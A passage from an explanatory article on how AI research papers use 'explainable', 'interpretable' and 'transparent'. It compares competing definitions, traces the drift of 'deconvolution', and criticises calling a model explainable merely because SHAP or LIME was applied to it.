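# Terminological drift in AI research: "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" in application papers

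## Black-box models, explanation tools and what counts as terminological drift

Researchers call an artificial intelligence (AI) model "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" when people can, in some sense, understand it. These words are common in application papers, which use AI on a problem in a field such as medicine, finance or engineering rather than propose or study AI methods, but their meaning varies. One team may call its model explainable because a reader can redo the calculation by hand. Another may use the same word for a model that nobody can follow, because a separate program lists which inputs mattered most for each prediction. Both teams may be right about their own models, but a reader who assumes the word means the same thing in both papers will misjudge one of them.

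Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for explaining AI systems, have not settled its vocabulary. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), nineteen researchers from computer science, philosophy, psychology and other disciplines listed the field's open problems and found that its central terms were not used uniformly. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 application papers. They had noticed that many researchers ran a popular software tool on a finished model and called the model explainable on that basis. In the papers they reviewed, most researchers had not tested whether the tool's output was any good. Such researchers use one of the three words as a label for their own model and present it to the reader as a property of the model.

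### Models and explanation tools

A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because the model is too large or because it is kept secret. A neural network may combine its inputs through millions of learned numbers, and publishing them all would still not let a reader see why one patient got a high score. Even a simple formula can be a black box to everyone outside the company that owns it if the company keeps it secret, though publishing the formula would fix that.

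An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough for people to follow directly, such as a short points score or a small decision tree, which sorts cases through yes-or-no questions. Decision trees are common in finance, where data mostly come as tables, and Longo and colleagues note that some scholars think black boxes improve only marginally on such classical methods. They also write that trees "supposedly" yield inherently interpretable models. The caution is reasonable, since a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than many neural networks.

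A post-hoc explanation is information about a model's outputs that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. The best-known type is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. The two most used tools for it are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). Both take a trained model and one case, such as a patient's record, along with some other records for comparison. Their general-purpose versions do not need access to the model's internals, because they run the model on altered copies of the record and measure how the output changes. The result is one number per input, positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. Users usually see these numbers as a bar chart or, for a photograph, as a coloured map over the pixels.

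Such a map can expose a bad model. Longo and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises horses by a copyright watermark that many of the horse photographs carry. The map helps less in another of their examples, where it highlights the teeth of a twenty-year-old whom the model has classed as a young adult. The user still does not know whether the model responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile.

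Attributions are also only one of several kinds of output. Other methods find a change to the inputs that would have reversed a decision, the training cases that most influenced it, or similar past cases. Mainali and Weber point out that a list of contributions does not describe a model's whole decision process. But the two attribution tools, SHAP and LIME, dominate. In May 2023, Google Scholar showed more than 12,500 citations for each of the papers that introduced them, compared with 2,193 for influence functions, which trace a prediction back to training cases.

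Three invented systems make the differences concrete. Each estimates the risk that a patient leaving hospital will be back within thirty days.

System A is a points score, and the entire model is printed on a card. The card has six items, such as an emergency admission in the past six months or a stay of more than a week, and each item is worth a fixed number of points. A nurse ticks the items that apply, adds up the points and reads the risk from a line at the bottom.

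System B consists of boosted decision trees. The training software builds several hundred small trees one after another, each correcting some of the error left by those before it. The system reads sixty fields from the patient's record and adds up the outputs of all the trees. Nobody on the ward could trace that sum, but the screen shows a SHAP bar chart beside each patient's risk, with perhaps a long bar to the right for two recent admissions and a short one to the left for age.

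System C is a neural network that a company sells to hospitals. The company keeps the code and weights secret, and hospital staff see only a risk score. The company does publish a description of the patients whose records it used for training, and the results of a trial of the system in hospitals.

### Drift and what resembles it

Terminological drift is a change in what people apply a technical term to as the term passes between authors, fields or years. Showing it requires an early text that uses the term for one thing, a later text that uses it for another, and a link between them, such as a citation or shared software, that makes it plausible that the later use grew out of the earlier one. For example, it would be drift if authors in 2012 called only systems like A interpretable, and by 2020 authors who cited them were using the word for systems like B. A survey of papers from a single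 year could not establish drift, however varied their usage.

Open disagreement over a definition looks different from drift in print, because the authors know about one another. They quote a rival definition and give reasons for rejecting it. If one group argues in print that the SHAP chart makes system B explainable and another group replies that it does not, the word has no agreed meaning, but readers of the exchange can see that.

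Two fields can also use the same word differently for decades without either changing its usage. The evidence would be usage that stays steady within each field but differs between them. Longo and colleagues count this among the obstacles to joint work in XAI, since each discipline may bring its own established usage. If lawyers had always used "transparent" for the kind of documents the maker of system C publishes, and programmers had always used it for readable code, the two groups would misunderstand each other even though the term had not drifted.

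Use with no definite meaning is the hardest of these to prove. A missing definition is weak evidence, since authors rarely define well-understood terms such as "median" either. The evidence is stronger when an author switches between "explainable" and "interpretable" with no change of meaning, or when no result the author could have obtained would have counted against the label. Mainali and Weber's review is relevant to this last point because they checked whether authors had evaluated their explanations in any way. Their count is good evidence about testing, but it pools papers from January 2016 to December 2022, so it is poor evidence about change over those years.

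One pattern can turn into another. A term that has drifted may settle into a different stable use in each of two fields, and a term that authors stretch often enough may lose any definite meaning.

### Three kinds of language misuse

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) wrote *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* for a debate workshop at a machine learning conference. They described misuse of language as one of four bad habits they saw in the field's papers, and divided it into suggestive definitions, overloaded technical terms and suitcase words.

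A suggestive definition names a new technical concept with a word or phrase that has an everyday meaning, so its connotations carry over without any argument for them. Examples include "curiosity" and "fear" for training techniques, "thought vectors" for part of a model, and "reading comprehension" for accuracy on a particular dataset. Once such a name exists, later authors confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it.

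Overloading a technical term means using it imprecisely or in a way that contradicts its precise meaning. It becomes terminological drift when other authors copy the misuse. Lipton and Steinhardt cite "covariate shift" as an example of overloading. In statistics, the phrase means that the distribution of a model's inputs changes while the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. The 2015 paper that introduced batch normalization, a widely used training technique, used it for any change in the distribution of a model's inputs. By 2018, that paper was the first result on Google Scholar for "covariate shift".

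Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used "suitcase word" for a word that packs together several distinct meanings, such as "consciousness" or "emotion". Lipton and Steinhardt put "interpretability" in this class. Two papers that use the word may therefore seem to be in dialogue when their authors mean different things by it. Lipton and Steinhardt do not want to ban suitcase words. "Artificial intelligence" works well enough as the name of a university department, but such words cause trouble when a technical argument depends on them.

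The essay gives chosen examples but no counts. Lipton and Steinhardt took many of them from their own papers and those of established researchers, to spare junior colleagues. They present as speculation both their claim that the habits are spreading and their list of causes, such as the field's rapid growth. Their classes also overlap. For example, they list "disparate impact" under suggestive definitions but describe it as overloading. The term names a doctrine of discrimination law that some machine learning researchers reduced to a simple equation. They also observe that either habit can help create a new suitcase word, as happened with "bias" in research on fair algorithms.

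### How "deconvolution" changed its meaning

"Deconvolution" is the best documented of the essay's examples. A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, along an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels under them and adds up the products. If a row of pixels is 3, 1, 2 and the filter has two weights, both equal to 1, the filter fits in two positions and the outputs are 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 2 = 3.

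In mathematics and signal processing, deconvolution means recovering a convolution's input from its output and filter. In this example, the output 4, 3 came from the row 3, 1, 2, but the rows 4, 0, 3 and 2, 2, 1 would have produced it too, so getting a single answer requires an assumption about the original. A transposed convolution instead spreads each output number back over the positions it came from, using the same weights, and adds the results where they overlap. From 4, 3 it makes 4, 7, 3, which has the length of the original row but the wrong values. In matrix terms, if convolution multiplies the input by a matrix C, deconvolution tries to undo that multiplication, while transposed convolution multiplies by C with its rows and columns swapped.

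When the term "deconvolution" became established in deep learning, it still had its mathematical meaning. *Deconvolutional Networks* (Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) treated an image as the sum of several feature maps, grids that record where a pattern occurs, each convolved with a learned filter. To analyse an image, the system had to work backwards from the image to the maps, which is deconvolution in the strict sense. The equations had more unknowns than constraints, so the method favoured maps with few non-zero entries and used algorithms from image deblurring to find the solution. The same model could also go from maps to image by ordinary convolution, which was easier, and later authors kept that direction.

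Three years later, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used the name "deconvnet" for a tool for examining an ordinary image classifier. Zeiler and Fergus picked one active unit in the trained network, set the rest of its layer to zero and passed the signal back down towards the pixels. At each layer, the deconvnet put values back at positions the classifier had recorded on the way up, removed negative values and applied transposed versions of the classifier's own filters. This no longer required solving a system of equations. Zeiler and Fergus noted part of the change themselves, writing that earlier deconvnets had learned features from images, while theirs served "just as a probe of an already trained convnet". They still wanted an approximate reconstruction of whatever had excited the unit, so the old name still partly fitted. The tool was itself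 a post-hoc explanation method, and Longo and colleagues list it with LIME and SHAP.

The aim of reconstruction disappeared in the next step. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) describes a network that assigns every pixel of a picture to a class such as "dog" or "road". The network produces a coarse grid of scores, which a layer with learnable weights enlarges to the size of the picture. The paper calls this operation "backwards convolution (sometimes called *deconvolution*)" and elsewhere refers simply to deconvolution layers. The 2016 revision calls the layer a "(backward) convolution layer" and presents "deconvolution" as a name that people sometimes use for it, although one sentence still refers to "a stack of deconvolution layers".

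Software helped spread the term "deconvolution layer". According to Shi, Caballero and colleagues (2016), in *Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?*, the layer had no specific name in the 2010 paper, became the "deconvolution layer" in Zeiler's later work, and then entered Caffe, a popular deep learning library, under that name. After the success of the visualization paper, researchers adopted the layer for segmentation, estimating motion in video and generating images. Shi and colleagues also list competing names, including transposed, fractional, sub-pixel, inverse, up and backward convolution.

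Radford, Metz and Chintala made an early objection in a figure caption in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), remarking that some recent papers "wrongly" called transposed convolutions deconvolutions. In a footnote to the January 2018 revision of *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016), Dumoulin and Visin advise against the term because a deconvolution is by definition the inverse of a convolution. They warn in a second footnote that the transposed operation is guaranteed to recover only the width and height of the input.

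These protests had limited effect. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015)

A survey of the field used "deconvolution" to "stay consistent with most literature". Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, acknowledged the other names but kept "deconvolution" for brevity. Dumoulin is also an author of the guide that advises against the word.

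Later papers handled the word "deconvolution" differently. *Recent progress in semantic image segmentation* (2018) presents the old definition, "the reverse calculation of convolution", as if it described the new enlarging layer. *A new prediction method of unsteady wake flow* (2019), an application paper about fluids, credits Zeiler with the concept, gives the mathematical definition, describes the enlarging layer, and then warns that the layer restores only the size of the original. *Modeling the 3D Milky Way using Machine Learning* (2020) explicitly states that the transposed convolution is not a true deconvolution. *Domain wall and Magnetic Tunnel Junction Hybrid for on-chip Learning* (2024) treats the two terms as synonyms without comment.

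The developers of the main software libraries have settled for a disclaimer about the name. PyTorch's documentation for *ConvTranspose2d* lists "deconvolution" as another name for the operation and adds that it does not compute a true inverse. TensorFlow's *The transpose of conv2d* has a similar note and traces the name to the 2010 paper. In the PyTorch forum thread *True deconvolution layer (not transposed convolution)?*, a user complained that the common usage made true deconvolution hard to search for. The user later accepted that a transposed convolution gave results equivalent to the layer they had wanted. This is only one anecdote, but it shows a reader who lost time because of the name and was still unsure what it left out.

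This history meets the test for drift because the early meaning has a mathematical definition, the later one is just as definite, and citations and software connect them. A dozen or so papers are too few to show how common each use was in any given year, but they do show that a term's meaning can change greatly without becoming vague, since anyone can check from the code whether a layer is a transposed convolution. There is no comparable check for "interpretable". Lipton and Steinhardt remark that it has no agreed meaning, which suggests that a historian of the word would struggle to find a fixed starting point.

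Their other main example is "generative model", whose meaning broadened. In the older statistical sense, a generative model describes the probability of the inputs, p(x), or of inputs and labels together, p(x, y), while a discriminative model describes only the probability of a label given an input, p(y | x). Lipton and Steinhardt observed that authors had begun to call any model generative if it produced realistic-looking data, such as pictures of faces. Some also used the term for discriminative models with complex outputs such as sentences, a mistake Lipton admits making in an earlier paper.

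The wider sense of "generative model" hid a shortcoming of two popular kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. From a full description of p(x) one can, in principle, work out how probable one part of an input is given another, such as the lower half of a face given the upper half. Lipton and Steinhardt pointed out that these generators could not do this. They warned that researchers can conceal a lack of progress by redefining an unsolved task as an easier one.

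## What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked what machine learning researchers meant when they called a model interpretable. Few explained, and their papers gave different reasons for wanting interpretability and different accounts of which models had it, so Lipton concluded that the word stood for several ideas. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) later called this kind of term a suitcase word.

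Lipton put these ideas into two groups. Transparency concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability covers anything else people can learn from a trained model, for instance from a feature attribution or similar past cases. A black-box model can have post-hoc interpretability. So can people, because they can give reasons for their decisions even though nobody can follow what their brains did to reach them. An author who accepts post-hoc interpretability as sufficient will call far more models interpretable than one who wants transparency.

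### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it. Lipton calls transparency of the whole model simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Whether they can depends on the person as well as the model. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but adds that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude.

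The obvious way to test simulatability is to give people the model and some inputs and see whether they arrive at the right outputs. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that scored multiple-choice answers about a formula's output, and mentions another study that measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's true output. The paper also notes that no set protocol exists. Researchers can therefore show that people fail to simulate a model, but they have no agreed score at which a model counts as simulatable.

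Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A branching point in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of an association. A model of any size can be decomposable, but a single part without a meaning, such as an anonymous input column, is enough to rule it out.

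The apparent meaning of a part may also depend on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those inputs, vaccination presumably stands in for membership of a vulnerable group. The weight has an intuitive reading in both models, but the two readings contradict each other.

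Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, researchers understand how the error varies with the weights and can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even for unseen data. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. This property matters to anyone who must retrain a model automatically on new data, but it doesn't help a nurse understand why a patient got a high score.

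Lipton introduced this vocabulary to make claims more exact, but later authors have changed what "algorithmic transparency" applies to, which is a small case of terminological drift. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output. Its example is a classifier that finds the most similar known case and copies that case's class. *Explainable AI* (2021) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also apply the term to the path from input to output, the latter while crediting Lipton's framework.

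The drift affects how the three properties relate. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat them as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is plausible if algorithmic transparency concerns the path from input to output. But the nesting does not follow from Lipton's definitions, since a person can add up the points on a scorecard without knowing how they were chosen.

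### Doshi-Velez and Kim: understandable to a human

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a machine learning system interpretable when one can explain or present it to people "in understandable terms", a definition they adapted from a dictionary. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, object that definitions of this type leave "understandable" undefined. They are right, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording also doesn't specify whether a person should understand the model or a single prediction.

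The definition gets its content from the tests that go with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would declare a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or even gradient boosted trees (the family to which system B belongs), and then look for the most accurate model in that class. In place of this habit they proposed three levels of evaluation:

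- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real users and a real task. If a model should help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose patients with it, and the researcher compares its explanations with ones that people wrote.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses simpler tasks, often with lay people. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what change to the input would alter it. In a forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations.
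- **Functionally grounded evaluation** uses no people. The researcher measures a proxy, such as the number of terms in the model, ideally after experiments with people have shown that the proxy is a good one.

Both simulation tasks can show a lack of understanding because they have right and wrong answers. The forced choice cannot do this on its own, since people may prefer an explanation that misleads them. The proxy measures need the fewest resources and are the easiest to misuse. A count of terms, for example, is evidence about interpretability only if someone has shown that fewer terms help the people in question.

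On this account, interpretability is a property of the combination of model, presentation, reader and task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, as hypotheses to test, that the reader's time and expertise both matter. A bedside decision allows little time, while a scientist may spend days on a model's output. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. They imagine a large table of results in which one entry would record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under thirty, which is a much narrower claim than "our model is interpretable".

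### Rudin: a constraint on the model's form

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats interpretability as a property of the model. An interpretable model is constrained in form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain. The constraint might limit the number of terms, or require that predicted risk never falls when a certain input rises. Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition is possible because useful constraints differ between domains.

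Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the idea as an optimisation problem. Among the candidate models f, training should find the one that minimises

(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f),

where z₁ to zₙ are the training cases and the loss measures the model's error on each. The number C sets how much accuracy the researcher would give up for a lower penalty. Suppose the loss is the share of cases the model gets wrong, the penalty is the number of leaves in a decision tree (the end points that carry its predictions), and C is 0.01. An extra leaf then earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

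A reader can use a program to check whether a model meets such a constraint, but only if the author names the constraint. Passing the check doesn't show that the constraint helps anyone, and Rudin and colleagues concede that a solution to the problem might still not be interpretable enough to use in practice. They usually want models for tabular data to use few inputs, but this would make no sense for photographs, because a classifier that looked at only a few pixels would be no easier to understand.

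Rudin sharply distinguishes interpretable models from explained ones. An explained model is a black box with a second model that approximates its behaviour. Rudin argues that the second model must be wrong somewhere, since if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. Even where the two models' predictions match, the second can mislead by using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this did not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. An approximation therefore cannot stand in for the model, though a user who knows its error rate may still learn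 something from it.

COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, yet Rudin judged from its documentation that it was a black box only because it was secret, and would be interpretable if its owner published it. In the same paper, Rudin calls COMPAS overly complicated and contrasts it with a list of three rules that predicts reoffending about equally well. So two models can both be interpretable in Rudin's sense even though one is far easier to use than the other.

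### Interpretability as a property of explanations

Markus and colleagues, who work in medical informatics, apply the word "interpretable" to explanations. An interpretable explanation must be compact, and it must be clear, meaning that it gives a single rationale and similar rationales for similar cases. They treat accuracy about the model as a separate property, called fidelity, so a bar chart could be perfectly interpretable and still be wrong about the model. A researcher could show that the charts lack clarity by finding two nearly identical patients whose charts give conflicting rationales.

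Yet the same article also describes models as "intrinsically interpretable". The two usages are compatible, because Markus and colleagues allow the model itself to serve as the explanation, as the card does in system A. But when a paper that follows them uses the phrase "interpretable AI", readers still have to find out whether the adjective describes the model or something supplied alongside it.

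In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) draw on the philosophy of science to argue that even the largest neural network already has an explanation. Its classification of an image can be deduced from all its weights, together with the numbers that encode the image and the rule that the most probable class wins. On one standard philosophical account, deducing an event from laws and facts explains it, however long the deduction. But complexity keeps people from understanding this explanation. Interpreting means turning one explanation into another that the user finds more understandable.

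Erasmus and colleagues then classify the ways of interpreting an explanation. A local interpretation covers only some of the cases the original explanation covers. For a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, "the output equals the input" is a local interpretation because it holds for positive inputs but not negative ones. An approximative interpretation replaces the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs, whereas an isomorphic one restates the same process in a more familiar form. LIME and SHAP are local and approximative. A partial interpretation keeps the fact to be explained and changes the explanation, while a total one replaces both. Erasmus and colleagues also point out that when researchers copy a useful network into a decision tree, the tree tends to become very large, so the gain in understanding shrinks as the copy gets more accurate.

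In this sense, interpretability is a relation between two explanations and a user. Its absence is hard to show, because a more understandable explanation might exist that nobody has found. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, add that the account departs from common usage. Computer scientists who want to interpret a network want to understand the network, and they don't usually have an explanation of it that they find obscure. The account does seem strained as a description of how researchers talk, but its classification of methods is useful on its own.

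### Where the verdicts split

The following table applies four of these senses to three difficult models and to systems A and B.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent | Interpretable for Rudin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with 10,000 correlated inputs | No | Doubtful | Mostly | Not without a further constraint |
| Decision tree with 500 leaves | For one case, not as a whole | Yes, if the inputs have meanings | In part | In part |
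| Linear model over neural network outputs | Only from those outputs onward | Only if the outputs have meanings | Only the linear part | Depends on the outputs |
| System A (points card) | Yes | Yes | The card does not show it | Yes |
| System B (boosted trees with a SHAP chart) | No | Hardly | In part | No |

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A person who took ten seconds per multiplication would need about 28 hours for 10,000 inputs. *Explainable AI* nevertheless lists logistic regression among the model types that have all three of Lipton's properties, though it adds that complexity affects whether a person can simulate a model. Lipton rejects such judgments about whole classes of models, because a linear model with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

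Correlated inputs also make the weights of a linear model harder to interpret. Suppose two inputs are always equal. Weights of 2 and 0 then give the same predictions as weights of 5 and −3, so the −3 does not mean that the second input lowers the risk. In this case, training is no longer guaranteed to have a single solution unless the procedure adds a condition such as a penalty on large weights. Rudin points out that when inputs are correlated, very different linear models can perform exactly equally well.

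Doshi-Velez and Kim's two simulation tasks could give opposite results for this model. Nobody could predict its output by hand, but a person who knows the current total and one input's weight can easily work out how far that input would have to move to change the decision. That answer would be correct for the formula but might be useless for a patient, because the patient's other inputs would tend to move as well.

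Whether the 500-leaf tree counts as simulatable depends on whether the reader has to follow the whole tree or a single prediction. The tree contains 499 questions, but if it is evenly balanced, a prediction for any one patient uses only about nine of them. Lipton anticipated this and suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work needed to make a prediction. The tree is simulatable only in the second sense.

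Rudin likewise allows that a model may fill several pages while the reason for each decision stays short. A bank might refuse loans under any of several hundred conditions, but it only has to show an applicant one condition that she met. Rudin and colleagues distinguish models whose full calculations people can understand from models that people can understand only in part, and generally prefer the first kind for tabular data. Under the penalty described above, with C at 0.01, training could never select the 500-leaf tree, because its penalty alone would be 5 and the error rate of any tree is at most 1. A smaller C might allow the tree, so the same definition can allow it or rule it out depending on the C that the researcher chooses.

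A linear model over neural network outputs may have only five inputs and five weights, so anyone can do the sum, but the model is not decomposable if nobody can say what the inputs mean. If a simple final sum were enough to make a model interpretable, most neural classifiers would qualify, because their last step is typically a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

Rudin describes a neural network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from training images, such as the throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It bases its decision on a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin counts such networks as interpretable because they actually compute their decisions from these comparisons. People can look at both image parts and judge the match, but they cannot see why the network scored them as similar.

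System A passes most tests easily. Its six items are also within the limit of about seven things that people can hold in mind at once, which Rudin cites as a reason for short models. Only its training is in doubt, because the card would look the same whether the points were chosen by a committee of doctors or by an algorithm such as RiskSLIM, which searches for the best small set of whole-number points.

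The definitions disagree most about system B. Each split in its trees has a plain meaning, such as "age over 75", but the number at the end of a branch only corrects the earlier trees, and few people could say what it means. Rudin would call B an explained black box. For Erasmus and colleagues, the SHAP chart is an interpretation, provided that staff understand it better than they understand the trees. Markus and colleagues would ask whether the chart is clear and compact, but would not call the trees interpretable either way. Doshi-Velez and Kim would not decide until someone had run a test with the nurses. A paper that called system B interpretable could be right, wrong or premature, depending on the definition.

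### Whether to keep the word

To remedy this confusion, Lipton proposes that any claim about interpretability specify a definition. An author who claims a form of transparency can show it directly. For claims of post-hoc interpretability, Lipton asks for a clear objective and evidence that the explanation achieves it.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, goes further and doubts that the concept is fit for its purpose. If "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms, nobody can judge whether a technical feature, such as a small number of terms, correctly formalizes it. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, one source of the problem is that people who ask for an interpretable system may want to know either what caused an output or what justifies it. A causal account of a neural network does not justify its output, just as a description of a person's firing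 neurons does not give their reasons.

Krishnan's other argument is that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and may be able to achieve that in other ways. A hospital that worries about unequal treatment could compare system B's error rates across groups of patients without understanding any of its trees. If the hospital describes its problem as a lack of interpretability, it may never consider this. Krishnan therefore recommends discussing the ends themselves where possible, but writes that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts" (quoted in Pedeferri).

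Beisbart and Räz think it is too quick to turn from interpretability to the purposes it serves. Understanding may be valuable in itself, and people may also want it for the same reason they want money, because it serves many purposes, including some they have not thought of yet. The error-rate comparison illustrates both their point and Krishnan's. It can show that system B treats one group worse, but someone who wants to repair the system will probably need to know something about how it works.

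They also argue that a concept can vary with its audience without being merely subjective. Engineers and patients ask different questions about a model, but whether an explanation answers a given question is a matter of fact. Rudin and colleagues defend a domain-specific notion of interpretability by comparing it with predictive performance. Performance has no single best measure, so researchers choose one that suits the problem. By the same reasoning, an interpretability measure is worth using if it helps with the problem at hand.

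The comparison supports the concept of interpretability well but does little to justify using the label alone. Researchers who report performance name the measure, because a score of 0.9 means nothing unless readers know what it measures. By that standard, researchers who call a system "interpretable" should also name a constraint, reader or task, which is close to what Lipton asked for in 2016. Krishnan could answer that the word then adds little, because once readers know that nurses can work out system A's score by hand, calling the card interpretable tells them nothing new.

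## What "explainable" can mean, and why running SHAP does not settle it

A system seems to be explainable if someone can explain it, so the meaning of "explainable" depends on what counts as an explanation, which researchers also disagree about. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) collects definitions from the literature. Some define an explanation as a simpler approximation of a model. Others define it as the set of features that contributed to a decision, an assignment of causal responsibility, or the degree to which an observer can understand the reasons for a decision. These definitions describe different types of thing, since an approximation is a piece of mathematics and a degree of understanding is a fact about a person. Palacio and colleagues also found circular definitions, which relied on undefined words such as "interpretation".

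Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, put "explanation" among Minsky's suitcase words. They complain that AI researchers switch between technical and everyday senses of it. A researcher can build something that meets a technical definition and then promote it as if it did what people expect of an explanation. They illustrate those expectations with a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the car was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. An answer that satisfies one may be useless to the other two.

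### Four senses of "explainable"

In the everyday sense, a system is explainable if it can answer a user's "why" question, so an author who uses the word this way has to say which user and which question. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". The first is about the software and the second is about the applicant's finances, so a correct answer to one may be wrong for the other.

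"Explainable" may also mean only that someone has applied a post-hoc method, such as SHAP, to the model. Anyone with the code can check this, but it is a weak claim because the method's output may still be poor.

Some authors use "explainable" more strictly, to mean that a faithful account of the model exists, one that accurately reflects what it computes. Researchers can test this by comparing the account with the model's behaviour. The account does not have to be short or clear. The full list of a neural network's weights and operations is perfectly faithful, as Erasmus and colleagues' argument implies, though nobody can understand it.

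Finally, "explainable" can mean that people demonstrably understand the output. This has to be shown with a user evaluation, such as the forward simulation task that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. User satisfaction is not enough. Gilpin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found in 1978 that people accept "placebic" information, which has the grammatical form of an explanation but no content. For example, if System B's screen said that a patient was at high risk "because the record matches a high-risk pattern", a nurse might be satisfied with that reason without learning anything from it.

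### From "we ran SHAP" to "our model is explainable"

Written out in full, the reasoning that Mainali and Weber noticed among researchers has three premises:

1. The researchers ran SHAP on the model.
2. SHAP's outputs are explanations.
3. A model that comes with explanations is explainable.

Researchers who say they ran SHAP usually did, but readers learn little from that. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this type rests on assumptions, such as what it means for an input to be absent and which reference case the method compares the prediction with. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Results can also depend on chance, and Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit model for which two approximate SHAP runs with different random seeds list different features as important. The choice of method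 matters even more. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means that both methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated).

The paper that introduced SHAP treats the tool's outputs as explanations by definition. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". Theirs adds a base value and one number per input, and the sum must equal the model's output for the case being explained. But countless sets of numbers have the right sum, and the definition doesn't specify what "interpretable" means. Palacio and colleagues instead define an explanation as a description of facts that helps a person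 understand something related to those facts. By that standard, a SHAP chart is an explanation only if it helps someone understand, and researchers who use SHAP would have to find out whether it does.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to the tools themselves. They note that LIME's creators never defined which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm became the definition of importance. Researchers who apply these tools can do something similar by treating the use of an explanation tool as the definition of "explainable", in which case no result can show that the label is wrong.

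Another reason not to call a model explainable just because it has explanations is that general-purpose SHAP works on any model that turns inputs into a number. If running it were enough, any predictive model could be made explainable, and the word would no longer distinguish one model from another. It would also attribute to the model something that a separate method produced, which is why Rudin distinguishes interpretable models from explained ones.

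An author could reply that "explainable" is the customary word for a model with a tool like SHAP attached. The argument is then valid, but its conclusion only repeats the premise that the model has such a tool. It seems to establish more only if the reader shifts to a stronger sense of "explanation" partway through, as a doctor who reads "explainable" in an abstract probably will.

### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

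SHAP takes its name from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to share the earnings of a team among players who contribute unequally. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the earnings are its output. Imagine that the inputs become known one at a time, in random order. Each one changes the output that the model would be expected to give. An input's Shapley value is the average of the change it makes, over all possible orders. In symbols,

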